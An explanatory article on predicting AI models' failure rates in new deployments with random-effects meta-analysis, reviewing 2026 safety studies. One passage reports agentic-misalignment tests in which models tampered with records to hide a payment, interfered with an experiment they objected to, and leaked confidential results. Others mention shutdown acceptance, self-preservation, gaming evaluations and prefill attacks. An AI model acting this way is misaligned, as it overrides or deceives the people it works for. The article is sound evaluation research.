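# Predicting a model's safety in new deployment environments from a limited set of test environments

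## What it means to treat test environments as a sample

A safety evaluation of an AI model places the model in a few test environments, runs it many times in each, and counts the runs that end in some unsafe behaviour, such as deleting files without permission. An environment is the combination of a task, a set of tools, written instructions, and the users who send the requests. The failure rate in an environment is the true probability that a run there ends in the unsafe behaviour. Evaluators observe only the number of failures and the number of runs, not the failure rate itself.

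After the evaluation, people use the model in environments that no evaluator built. A hospital that wants to deploy it may know that it rarely failed in the tests, but also needs to know how often it might fail on the hospital's own tasks, tools and staff included. The test results help predict this only to the extent that the hospital's setting resembles the tested ones. Even then, the more failure rates vary between environments, the wider the predicted range should be.

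Medical statisticians have worked on a similar problem for decades. A meta-analysis combines separate studies of one question, such as a dozen trials of the same drug in different countries. The trials' results differ partly by chance and partly because the drug works better in some places than in others. Random-effects meta-analysis treats the true effects in the trials as draws from a common distribution, estimates its spread, and uses that spread to predict the range of effects the drug might have somewhere else. The same method can be applied to safety testing if each environment is treated as a study.

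### Six environments and one misleading interval

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times in each of six environments and counts 4, 8, 12, 20, 40 and 60 failures.

| Environment | Failures in 1,000 runs | Measured failure rate | Measured log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | −5.52 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8% | −4.82 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.2% | −4.41 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.0% | −3.89 |
| 5 | 40 | 4.0% | −3.18 |
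| 6 | 60 | 6.0% | −2.75 |

The log-odds of a failure rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The random-effects calculations use this scale.

The quickest summary pools all the runs. That gives 144 failures in 6,000, or 2.4%, and the textbook formula for a proportion gives a narrow 95% interval of about 2.0% to 2.8%. None of the six environments has a measured rate inside that interval. Five of the rates are well outside it, and the sixth, 2.0%, is just below the lower end, which is 2.01% before rounding.

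The interval is calculated correctly. The formula assumes that all 6,000 runs share one probability of failure, and the interval shows how far chance could have moved the pooled rate. For these data, it is also nearly right as a range for the average failure rate across these six environments, if people use all six equally often. But a deployer whose setting is not one of the six needs a range for the failure rate in that setting, which this interval does not provide.

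The size of the error from pooling depends on the data. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured it on programming tests, running 16 models on 99 problems five times under each of two prompts. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for generalising to new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of 99. They also give a formula for the error in generalising to new problems. If each problem gets R runs, and ρ is the share of the variance in single-run outcomes that comes from differences between problems, pooling makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1)ρ). With their ρ of about 0.74 and five runs per problem, the factor is about two. In the six environments above, ρ is only about 0.02, because failures are rare and most of the variation in single runs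 is due to chance. But because each environment gets 1,000 runs, the pooled interval is still too narrow by a factor of about 4.5 for generalising beyond those six.

So there are two uncertainties, and they have different remedies. With four failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate in environment 1 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, and ten times as many runs would narrow that range a great deal. The gap between environments 1 and 6, four failures against 60, is far too large to be due to chance. More runs would measure that gap more exactly but would not shrink it. As an estimate of the rate in environments in general, the average across the six would lose only about 5% of its variance even with unlimited runs. Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit in real data. Compared with running each problem once, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by 14% for the median model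 and by 23% at most.

### The random-effects model

The random-effects model gives each uncertainty its own line. Write θⱼ for the true log-odds in environment j, and yⱼ for the log-odds that the evaluator measured there. Then

yⱼ ~ Normal(θⱼ, vⱼ)

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The line for yⱼ describes how the measured value scatters around the true one with variance vⱼ, the within-environment variance, which shrinks as the evaluator adds runs. The line for θⱼ describes how the environments' true log-odds scatter around a mean μ with variance τ² (tau squared), the between-environment variance, which adding runs does not reduce. The standard deviation of true log-odds across environments is τ.

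If τ were zero, every environment would have the same failure rate and pooling would be right. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) argues that a τ of zero is seldom credible outside cases like repeated measurements of a physical constant, because studies in medicine and the social sciences differ in so many ways. Test environments differ in at least as many ways. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) argues that even when the data yield an estimate of exactly zero, it is still reasonable to suppose that the estimate is too low and that some variation remains.

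The analysis uses log-odds because a normal distribution describes failure rates poorly. The six measured rates have a mean of 2.4% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a normal distribution fitted to them directly would put its middle 95% between −1.9% and 6.7%, but a failure rate can't be negative. Log-odds can take any value, and converting them back with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) always gives a rate between 0 and 1. Equal steps on the log-odds scale also multiply the odds by equal factors. Adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and, when failures are rare, multiplies the failure rate by nearly as much. On this scale the step from 0.4% to 0.8% is about as large as the step from 2% to 4%, which suits data whose highest rate is 15 times the lowest.

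The six measured log-odds have a mean of −4.1 and a standard deviation of 1.03. The average measurement-error variance, vⱼ, is under a tenth of the total variance, and subtracting it leaves a τ² of roughly 1. There are more careful estimators, but they can disagree with only six environments. With a τ of 1, an environment one standard deviation worse than typical has about 2.7 times the typical odds of failure.

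Both lines assume a normal distribution, but the assumption is better supported for the measurements than for the true log-odds. As Mátrai and colleagues explain, the central limit theorem justifies it for the measurements once the samples are large. The approximation is weaker in environment 1, which had only four failures. For the true log-odds, the theorem applies only if the differences between environments are the sum of many small independent influences. If a model badly misuses one tool that only some environments include, the true log-odds would form two clusters instead of a bell curve.

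Higgins and colleagues concede that people usually assume a normal distribution without convincing evidence. They still do so themselves, because a prediction that assumes no shape is close to useless. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees only that at least 95% of true values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. With a mean of −4.1 and a τ of 1, the guaranteed range runs from 0.02% to 59%.

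### Exchangeability, and what the population could be

Predicting a model's safety in a new environment requires an assumption that links that environment to the tested ones. The random-effects model assumes exchangeability, which means that nothing known beforehand suggests the new environment is safer or less safe than the tested ones, although their rates usually differ. Formally, shuffling the labels does not change the joint distribution of θ₁, …, θ_K and θ_new, where K is the number of tested environments.

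The table lists the environments in order of danger, but that order came from the runs, so it doesn't by itself rule out exchangeability. If an evaluator could have written down the order before the first run, the environments were not exchangeable for that evaluator, who had information that the statistical model leaves out. Higgins and colleagues suggest adding the known features to the model as explanatory variables and assuming exchangeability only for what those features leave unexplained.

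Exchangeability is enough to calculate how likely a new environment's measured rate is to fall outside the tested range, without assuming a normal curve. Suppose the evaluator will also run the new environment 1,000 times. If all seven environments are exchangeable, then before any results are in, each is equally likely to have the highest measured rate. Ignoring ties, the new environment has a one-in-seven chance of a higher rate than all six others, and a two-in-seven chance, about 29%, of a rate above or below their range. The range of the tested rates, 0.4% to 6.0% here, is therefore too narrow to use as the range to expect in deployment.

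A team that writes a suite of six environments by hand does not draw them from a larger population, although the phrase "common distribution" suggests that it does. Higgins and colleagues discuss two ways to make sense of the phrase. In the classical interpretation, the observed effects behave like independent draws from an imaginary, infinite population of effects. They warn against also imagining that the studies are a random sample of possible studies, because researchers design each study in light of earlier ones. Evaluators likewise often write a test environment because an earlier one turned up something worrying. In the Bayesian interpretation, exchangeability is a judgement about similarity and needs no sampling mechanism, which Higgins and colleagues consider a substantial philosophical advantage.

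Not having to describe an imaginary population is an advantage for the theory, but it mostly replaces one difficulty with another for the deployer. The hospital must instead be able to say sincerely that it knows of nothing that makes its own setting more or less dangerous than the six in the table. A well-informed deployer cannot say this if the evaluators sought out environments where the model was likely to behave unsafely, or if the developer trained the model on environments much like the tested ones.

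A company that keeps a register of its actual deployments is in a better position because it can pick test environments from the register at random. The test environments then come from a real population, and random selection makes them exchangeable, at least with other deployments on the same register.

Most suites fall short of this, and Zhou and colleagues openly acknowledge that theirs does. They took the most recent problems from a public website of programming exercises. The nearest population they can define is the public problems released up to a date in March 2026, but their set contains every problem from one period rather than a random sample of that population. They call treating the set as a sample from this population an idealisation, and they also report results for the fixed set of problems.

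### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval here is a range for the average over environments, μ. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true failure rate of one new environment with a stated probability. The two can be far apart. If we assume for simplicity that τ is exactly 1, the six environments give a 95% confidence interval for μ of about −4.9 to −3.3 in log-odds, or 0.7% to 3.7% as failure rates. But the middle 95% of a population centred on −4.1 with a τ of 1 runs from −6.1 to −2.1, or 0.2% to 10.5%.

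With 600 environments instead of six, and the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would shrink to between 1.5% and 1.8%, but the range that holds 95% of environments would still be 0.2% to 10.5%. With only six environments, a real prediction interval must be wider than that range because the evaluator has to estimate both μ and τ.

(A log-odds of −4.1 converts to 1.6%, well under the pooled 2.4%. Converting μ back gives the failure rate of the median environment, and a few bad environments pull the arithmetic average above the median. Someone who cares about the total number of failures across all deployments needs the average.)

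Higgins and colleagues show that two data sets can have the same mean and confidence interval even when the effect varies far more in one than in the other. The first is a real set of eight trials of albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients, whose results show no detectable variation beyond chance. The second is an artificial set of 80 studies, built to give the same estimated mean and standard error, in which the effect changes direction from study to study. Someone who saw only the mean and its confidence interval could not tell the two sets apart. Similarly, a safety report that gives only an average failure rate and its error bar doesn't show how much the failure rate varies between environments.

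The same authors give an example with real data. In 14 studies of how easily people with eating disorders switch between tasks, the 95% interval for the average deficit ran from 0.19 to 0.53 in standardised units. The prediction interval for the true effect in a new study was wider, from −0.01 to 0.74, and included zero. So although there is a deficit on average, a new study might still find a population without one.

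AI research now has at least one example of its own, though it is about accuracy, not safety. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) compared an off-the-shelf system, Jev, with a classifier trained separately for each of ten collections of social-media posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, Jev scored 0.009 lower on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.040 lower to 0.007 higher. They then treated the ten collections as a sample and calculated a 95% prediction interval for an eleventh, which ran from 0.22 lower to 0.20 higher. Either system could therefore do much better than the other on a new collection, even though their average scores are close.

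A prediction interval of this kind is for the true failure rate of the new environment. If the deployer tests that environment with 100 runs, the measured rate will vary more than the interval allows for, because it also includes sampling error.

As Mátrai and colleagues define it, a 95% prediction interval contains the true effect of a new study in 95% of repetitions of the whole procedure: collecting the studies, calculating the interval, and drawing the new study. Any one published interval can contain more or less than 95% of the population of true effects. They found that when there are few studies, most intervals contain nearly the whole population, and the average is 95% only because some contain much less. A deployer with a single interval cannot tell which kind it is.

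### Where the idea comes from

Random-effects models were already standard in meta-analysis by 2009, but analysts used them almost entirely to estimate the mean. Higgins and colleagues argued that year that this often left out the key results. They rated the prediction for a new study as potentially the most relevant and complete inference a meta-analysis can offer, because people review research in order to apply it somewhere new. Non-Bayesian statisticians had given this prediction little attention, and Higgins and colleagues proposed a simple formula for it.

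According to Mátrai and colleagues, most of the common meta-analysis programs now offer prediction intervals, though their default formulas differ. Researchers are still improving these formulas. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, note that conventional intervals can contain the true value less often than they should because they do not fully account for uncertainty about the variance between studies.

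Psychologists reached the same idea earlier. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticized what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An experimenter who wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs tests volunteers on some of each. The usual analysis treated the volunteers as a sample of people but treated the chosen words as though they were the whole language, so a significant result might reflect only the particular words on the list. Clark proposed treating the words as a sample too.

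Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976). They found that tests which treated only the people, or only the words, as a sample could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

Raaijmakers and colleagues objected to Clark's argument in 1999, according to lecture slides by Schuurman (2011). They argued that experimenters seldom pick words at random. Experimenters match the two lists for properties such as length and frequency, which removes much of the variation that worried Clark. If the matching is careful, they argued, the ordinary analysis over people is enough.

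That is a fair point about comparisons, and it also applies in AI, where running two models in the same environments removes much of the variation from the difference between them. But it does little to help the hospital, which wants to know how often one model will fail in its own setting and so has no second list to match.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended this criticism in *The generalizability crisis* (2022). He argues that psychologists routinely model differences between people as random but rarely do the same for tasks, stimuli and research sites, even though they mean to generalise over those too. They then draw sweeping conclusions that the statistics do not support. The same criticism applies to much AI safety testing, which rarely models environments as random even though its conclusions are meant to generalise over them.

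### How far AI evaluation has come

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of runs that pass or fail. Benchmark makers typically report that proportion without an error bar, and some call it the probability of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues prefer "observed frequency", which does not imply that the proportion will be the same in other settings.

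A better approach is to treat the questions in a test as a sample. Miller argues for this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), calculating standard errors as if the questions were drawn from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. When questions come in related groups, Miller treats the groups as the units. On two popular tests, this made the standard errors larger, in some cases by a factor of three or more. *PRISM* (2026), a study of whether altering a model's internal activations can prevent unsafe actions with tools, takes the same approach to safety data. Each main arm has 800 responses from 40 scenarios in 19 families. The paper states that these are not 800 independent cases, and it calculates its intervals by resampling whole families. These intervals are for the average effect and don't give a range for the effect in a new family.

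Evaluators who vary the environment don't always count it as a source of uncertainty. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 medical questions under six deployment conditions, and calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling the questions. These intervals show how results might change with other questions under the same six conditions, but they give little information to a clinic working under a different condition.

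*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, goes further and splits the variance of each system's scores between scenarios and repeated trials. Scenarios that were hard for one system were often not hard for another, and once the analysis accounted for this, the scenario by itself explained a median of only 8% of the variation in scores. If safety varies in the same way, τ is specific to a model and a population of environments, and evaluators will have to estimate it again for each model.

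Forecasts have also been made for real deployments. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered in advance a predicted rate for each category of behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, then checked the predictions against use of the model between 7 and 21 days after release. Registering the predictions makes this a much harder test than most evaluations face. But each rate covered all the sampled traffic together, so a hospital that accounts for a small share of that traffic could have a very different rate with little effect on the overall one.

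The statistics needed to answer the hospital's question have been available since 2009, and Piccolo and colleagues have shown that they work on AI test data. But as of early December 2026, no safety assessment on the preprint server arXiv appears to report a meta-analytic prediction interval for a new deployment. A developer's own documents may contain one.

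## How much measured safety changes between environments

The six environments in the example are invented, so their τ of about 1 is not evidence about real models. The ideal study would measure one unsafe behaviour of one model in a few dozen settings drawn at random from its actual deployments. The closest published studies, all from 2026, run the same models on the same questions in several set-ups that the researchers chose.

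### The same questions through different software

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested the February 2026 versions of six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered questions from four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about short passages. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer incorrectly. The third benchmark mixes dangerous requests, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The fourth measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

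Each model answered the questions directly and then through three scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that decides what the model sees and how often it runs. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use a few simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them in separate calls, and combines the answers in a final call. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

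On average, models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when called directly, and about 0.8 points less often under ReAct and under the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras had preregistered as negligible. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

Individual results moved a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. The table below gives sycophancy failure rates, counting unreadable answers as failures. Gemini is missing because its answers to those questions mistakenly came from an older version. The last column is the standard deviation of the four log-odds in the row.

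| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | SD of log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.5% | 58.4% | 54.5% | 54.2% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 52.8% | 49.8% | 67.8% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 58.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% | 0.20 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 67.8% | 70.0% | 68.2% | 66.6% | 0.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.0% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 70.2% | 0.59 |

On the same sycophancy questions, Opus became 16.8 points less safe under map-reduce and Llama 4 became 18.8 points safer. The average change over the five models was only 0.4 points, so it doesn't reflect the large changes in these two. For GPT-5.2 and Mistral, the spread is no larger than chance would produce with about 500 questions per cell, so a single τ shared by all the models would fit none of them well.

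The multi-agent scaffold's harm also shows up only when the BBQ questions are split by type. The critic raised the share of correct "unknown" answers from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage didn't contain the answer, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when it did.

Gringras also finds that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the scaffold explains 0.5%. The low figure for scaffolds does not show that they hardly matter, for two reasons.

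One problem is that these are shares of the variance in single responses, which are mostly unpredictable. In the invented example, the share is about 2%, yet the failure rates differ by a factor of 15. The other problem is that the 0.5% covers only a scaffold's average effect over all models and benchmarks. Effects that depend on the model or the benchmark go into separate terms: 1.5% for scaffold and benchmark together, 0.5% for model and scaffold, and roughly 0.8% for the combination of all three. A deployer has one model, so all of those terms count towards its τ.

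The 15.1% figure has the opposite fault. Models called directly failed 66% of the time on the sycophancy benchmark, where failure means agreeing with the user, and 9% of the time on BBQ, where it means choosing the wrong answer about a passage. That gap is between two different behaviours, tested with different questions, so it is weak evidence of how much one behaviour would change if the model moved to a new setting. The scaffold comparisons are closer to τ as defined here because they keep the behaviour and the questions the same.

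### What map-reduce did to the questions

Part of the map-reduce effect arose because most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and splitting a question into sub-questions usually removed the answer options. Gringras traced the text that each call received and found markers of answer options in half of the 150 original questions, but in at most 5 of the inputs at any of the three worker positions. The final call still received the full question.

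Gringras then put the options back into the workers' instructions and reran 200 questions on five models. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of them and none of it for Llama 4. In a small trial with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, a map-reduce chain from LangChain, a software toolkit, lost 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's own version. The workers in the LangChain version saw the original question.

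So two pieces of software that share the name "map-reduce" can be quite different environments, which makes it hard to look up a deployment's failure rate from a few labels. The effect is still real, because a company that used the careless version would get that version's results.

Answer format affects measured safety even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 matched questions once with options to choose from and once in their own words. Open answers scored 19.6 points safer on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test used as a control, open answers scored 9.2 points lower. The format also changed which model ranked first on sycophancy, from GPT-5.2 with options to Opus 4.6 without them.

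When failures are rare, a difference of a few percentage points can be a large relative change. The BBQ gap is the smallest of the three in percentage points, but the models failed 34 times in 600 with options and 5 times in 600 without, about a sevenfold difference. In log-odds, the BBQ gap is about 2.0, compared with 0.8 for sycophancy.

Gringras acknowledges that the format comparison also changes how answers are scored. A program reads the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judges the open answers, and judges can disagree. The gaps therefore combine a change in the model's behaviour with a change in the scoring. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which is an unusual conflict of interest. With Opus left out, the map-reduce effect is still 5.6 points, down from 7.3.

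### Would other tests put the models in the same order?

Safety reports often average several benchmarks into one score. Gringras asks whether such an average would rank the models the same way with other benchmarks and scaffolds. He uses generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. Similarly, when several examiners each mark several essays by every pupil, an exam board wants to know whether the pupils would rank in the same order with other examiners and essay topics.

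The theory calls each thing that could have been different a facet. The exam board's facets are examiners and topics, and Gringras's are scaffolds and benchmarks. A facet is fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels tested, and random if those levels represent a larger population, as when test environments are treated as a sample. Gringras treats both scaffolds and benchmarks as random.

The calculation starts with 80 safety rates: five models (without Gemini), each in four set-ups on four benchmarks. The theory writes every rate as a sum of terms:

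rate = overall mean + model + scaffold + benchmark + model×scaffold + model×benchmark + scaffold×benchmark + remainder

The model term is how much safer one model would be than the others, averaged over the whole population of tests. The model×benchmark term is how much better a model does on one benchmark than expected from its general level and the benchmark's difficulty. The variance of each term is called a variance component.

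Nobody can observe the model term directly. An evaluator sees five averages, each over 4 scaffolds and 4 benchmarks, and those averages also differ because each model happened to get tests that suited it well or badly. Writing m, s and b for model, scaffold and benchmark, the variance of the averages is

σ²(m) + σ²(ms)/4 + σ²(mb)/4 + σ²(msb)/16

where σ²(msb) belongs to the remainder. The interactions shrink with the number of tests because good and bad luck partly cancel. The analysis estimates them from how unevenly each model performs across the 80 rates, subtracts their contribution from the variance of the averages, and is left with σ²(m). The generalizability coefficient G is then σ²(m) divided by the whole sum. A G of 1 would mean that other tests would reproduce the differences between the models exactly, and a G of 0 that the differences came entirely from the choice of tests.

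Gringras's estimate of σ²(m) is about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points between models. G is 0.251, so the interactions must add about 0.0021, three times as much. Most of that comes from model×benchmark, whose standard deviation works out at about 8 points. Models therefore differed more in their strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks than in their overall safety. Gringras projects that G would rise only to 0.51 with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, which is six times as many combinations.

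The 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, nearly the whole range of possible values. It comes from 10,000 bootstrap draws. For each draw, five models were picked at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and G was recalculated. A typical draw contains only three or four different models, so the wide interval is not surprising. About 18% of the draws gave a G above 0.70.

The interval is so wide that the true G for these benchmarks could be 0, or it could be high enough for an ordinary psychological test. The study therefore shows neither that average safety scores are reliable nor that they are worthless. Gringras concludes only that their reliability has not been shown, and argues that companies should not decide whether to deploy a model based on a single composite score.

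If anything, the interval understates the uncertainty, because the bootstrap resamples the models but keeps the same four benchmarks in every draw, even though under the theory they are also a sample. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.58, so the estimate is weak evidence about benchmarks in general.

G also leaves out how hard each benchmark is overall, which matters to a deployer. A benchmark that is hard for every model lowers all their scores together without changing their order, so σ²(b) doesn't appear in the formula. The theory has a second coefficient for absolute levels, usually written Φ, which adds the scaffold, benchmark and scaffold×benchmark components to the denominator. A rough calculation from the published benchmark averages puts Φ below 0.1. For a single model, τ² (here on the scale of rates) is the sum of every component except σ²(m).

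### Thirty-four models in six clinical conditions

A second set of measurements comes from a single field, radiology. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* tested 34 models on radiology questions under six conditions. Before the test, a radiologist marked the wrong options that could lead to real harm if a doctor acted on them. A model makes a high-risk error when it chooses one of these options.

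| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| A clinician's explanation supporting the correct answer | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Text from a single search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search and reasoning system | 78.1% | 10.3% |
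| As much retrieved text as the model can take in | 74.0% | 10.6% |

The condition explains 45% of the variance in high-risk error rates, and model family (Llama, Qwen and so on) explains 8%. Both are shares of the variance among 204 average rates, one for each model in each condition. Averaging removes most of the noise in single answers, so these percentages are not comparable with the 0.5% for scaffolds.

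Two rows of the table account for nearly all of the 45%. In one, the clinician wrote the explanations knowing the correct answer. According to the study, this condition is an upper bound that no hospital could deploy. The other uses the same text with a distracting sentence added. In the remaining four conditions, which a hospital could use, the average high-risk error rate ranges only from 9.6% to 12.0%, so a hospital choosing among them would see much less variation than the 45% suggests.

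Even among those four, some differences between models don't show up in the averages. One of the outcomes is dangerous overconfidence, meaning a risky wrong answer that the model repeats consistently when asked again. Its average rate was 8.0% both without any extra text and with the multi-step search system, but 14 of the 34 models improved with the search system and 18 got worse.

The choice of questions may matter more than any of these conditions. When models received no extra text, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for nearly half of all high-risk errors. On the worst one, 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option. A clinic that saw such cases twice as often would have a much higher failure rate with the same software. All six conditions used the same 200 questions, so comparing them doesn't capture the change in case mix that a real move to a new hospital would bring.

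### A single ranking and many different rates

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty under pressure, protecting private data and accepting shutdown. A language model scored each conversation from 1 to 5. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.54. In a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation, one dominant dimension accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the next for 7.8%. Self-preservation was the only behaviour negatively related to the dominant dimension, and the relationship was weak.

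Even if alignment is one thing, a few tests would not necessarily reveal a model's safety everywhere. Petrova and Burden suggest that a general score might predict how a model performs on untested behaviours. But they first standardise the scores for each behaviour by subtracting the average over models and dividing by the spread, which removes all information about how hard the behaviour is.

A consistent ranking of models across environments is compatible with any value of τ. Suppose three models fail in 1%, 2% and 4% of runs in one environment, and in 10%, 20% and 40% in another. After standardising, the two sets of scores are identical. The analysis would find that a single dimension explains all the variation in the scores, even though every model fails ten times as often in the second environment.

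The unstandardised scores vary widely. The average over models was 2.56 for protecting private data and 4.83 for not gaming evaluations. The top model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored a perfect 5.00 on protecting private data but 3.36 on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The scores cover different behaviours as well as different environments, so the gaps between them don't estimate τ for any one behaviour.

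That resolves the apparent conflict over absolute rates, but the two studies may still conflict on ranking, because Gringras's G also measures ranking and came out low. A standard formula converts the average correlation between tests, r, into a value comparable to G. For k tests, the reliability of their average is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Four tests with an average correlation of 0.54 give 0.82, which is within Gringras's interval (upper limit 0.879). The two studies are therefore statistically compatible, mainly because Gringras's estimate is so imprecise.

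The two findings may also reflect a real difference between the sets of models tested. Petrova and Burden's 24 models include small, cheap ones as well as the best from each company, and a ranking is easier to reproduce when the models differ widely. Their general dimension correlated at 0.72 with an index of overall capability among the 19 models that had an index score. Gringras compared five large models whose general levels were close enough that each model's particular strengths could change the ranking. Petrova and Burden warn that 24 models are too few to be sure of a structure among 37 behaviours.

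Tests of autonomous agents give less clear results. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran newer models 20 times each in three simulated workplaces. In the first, the model could interfere with an experiment it had objected to. In the second, a company founder asked it to help hide a suspicious payment. In the third, it could leak confidential safety results.

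| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with records | Leaked results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Among the 12 models tested in both of the first two scenarios, the rates were almost uncorrelated (about −0.1). One plausible reason is that the scenarios test for opposite faults. A model that tampers with records is obeying a user it should refuse, while a model that interferes with the experiment is overriding a user who has made a decision. A very obedient model, as Grok 4.3 seems to be, would do very badly in the records scenario and well in the experiment scenario.

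Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these rates. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models, so a low rate may only mean that nobody searched for the scenarios in which that model fails. This also makes the scenarios far from a random sample of deployments. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a model's rate in one risky setting reliably predicts its rate in another.

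### How large τ appears to be

Converting the average rates to log-odds allows a rough comparison with the invented example. The last column assumes that the log-odds of failure are normally distributed across environments with the given τ. It gives the factor, above or below the median odds, within which 95% of environments would fall.

| What changes between environments | Standard deviation of log-odds | Factor for the odds |
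| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffold, averaged over models and benchmarks | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| Scaffold, for Llama 4 on sycophancy | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| Clinical condition, the four usable ones | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Clinical condition, all six | 0.70 | 4 |
| Benchmark, with direct calls | 1.27 | 12 |
| The invented example | about 1 | 7 |

For most models, a τ of 1 is high compared with the effect of changing only the software around the model. It is lower than the figure for changing the benchmark, but that figure mixes different behaviours. A new deployment usually changes the task, the users and the software together, and none of these studies changed all three while counting the same unsafe behaviour. From the table, I think τ for such a move is probably above 0.2 and could well be near 1, but there is little evidence to justify a more exact estimate.

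Rare failures could be worse than the table implies. A single software change, to map-reduce, raised DeepSeek's rate of biased answers to ambiguous BBQ questions from 2.7% to 28.9%, an increase of 2.7 in log-odds. Knowing in advance which features of an environment cause such increases would help prediction a great deal, and the UK AI Security Institute has studied this question.

Four or six environments also give only a rough estimate of the spread between them. If the true log-odds follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation calculated from four environments runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the calculated value. For Llama 4's 0.59, this gives a τ between roughly 0.3 and 2.2.

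## Measuring the failure rate inside one environment

The random-effects model needs two numbers from each environment: the measured log-odds y and the within-environment variance v. Both come from a count of x failures in n runs:

y = ln(x/(n − x))

v ≈ 1/x + 1/(n − x)

The variance formula is an approximation. A measured proportion has variance p(1 − p)/n, and a small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of that factor gives 1/(np(1 − p)), which equals 1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)). The evaluator doesn't know p, so they use the observed x in place of np.

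Environment 1 had 4 failures in 1,000 runs, so the variance of its log-odds is v = 1/4 + 1/996 = 0.251. The standard error is 0.50, and a 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.15% to 1.1%. Environment 6 had 60 failures in the same number of runs, so v = 1/60 + 1/940 = 0.018, and the interval is 4.7% to 7.7%. The variance is 14 times larger in environment 1 because nearly all of v comes from the 1/x term, where x is the number of failures. To measure environment 1 as precisely as environment 6 on the log-odds scale, the evaluator would need about 14,000 runs.

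### What goes wrong when failures are rare

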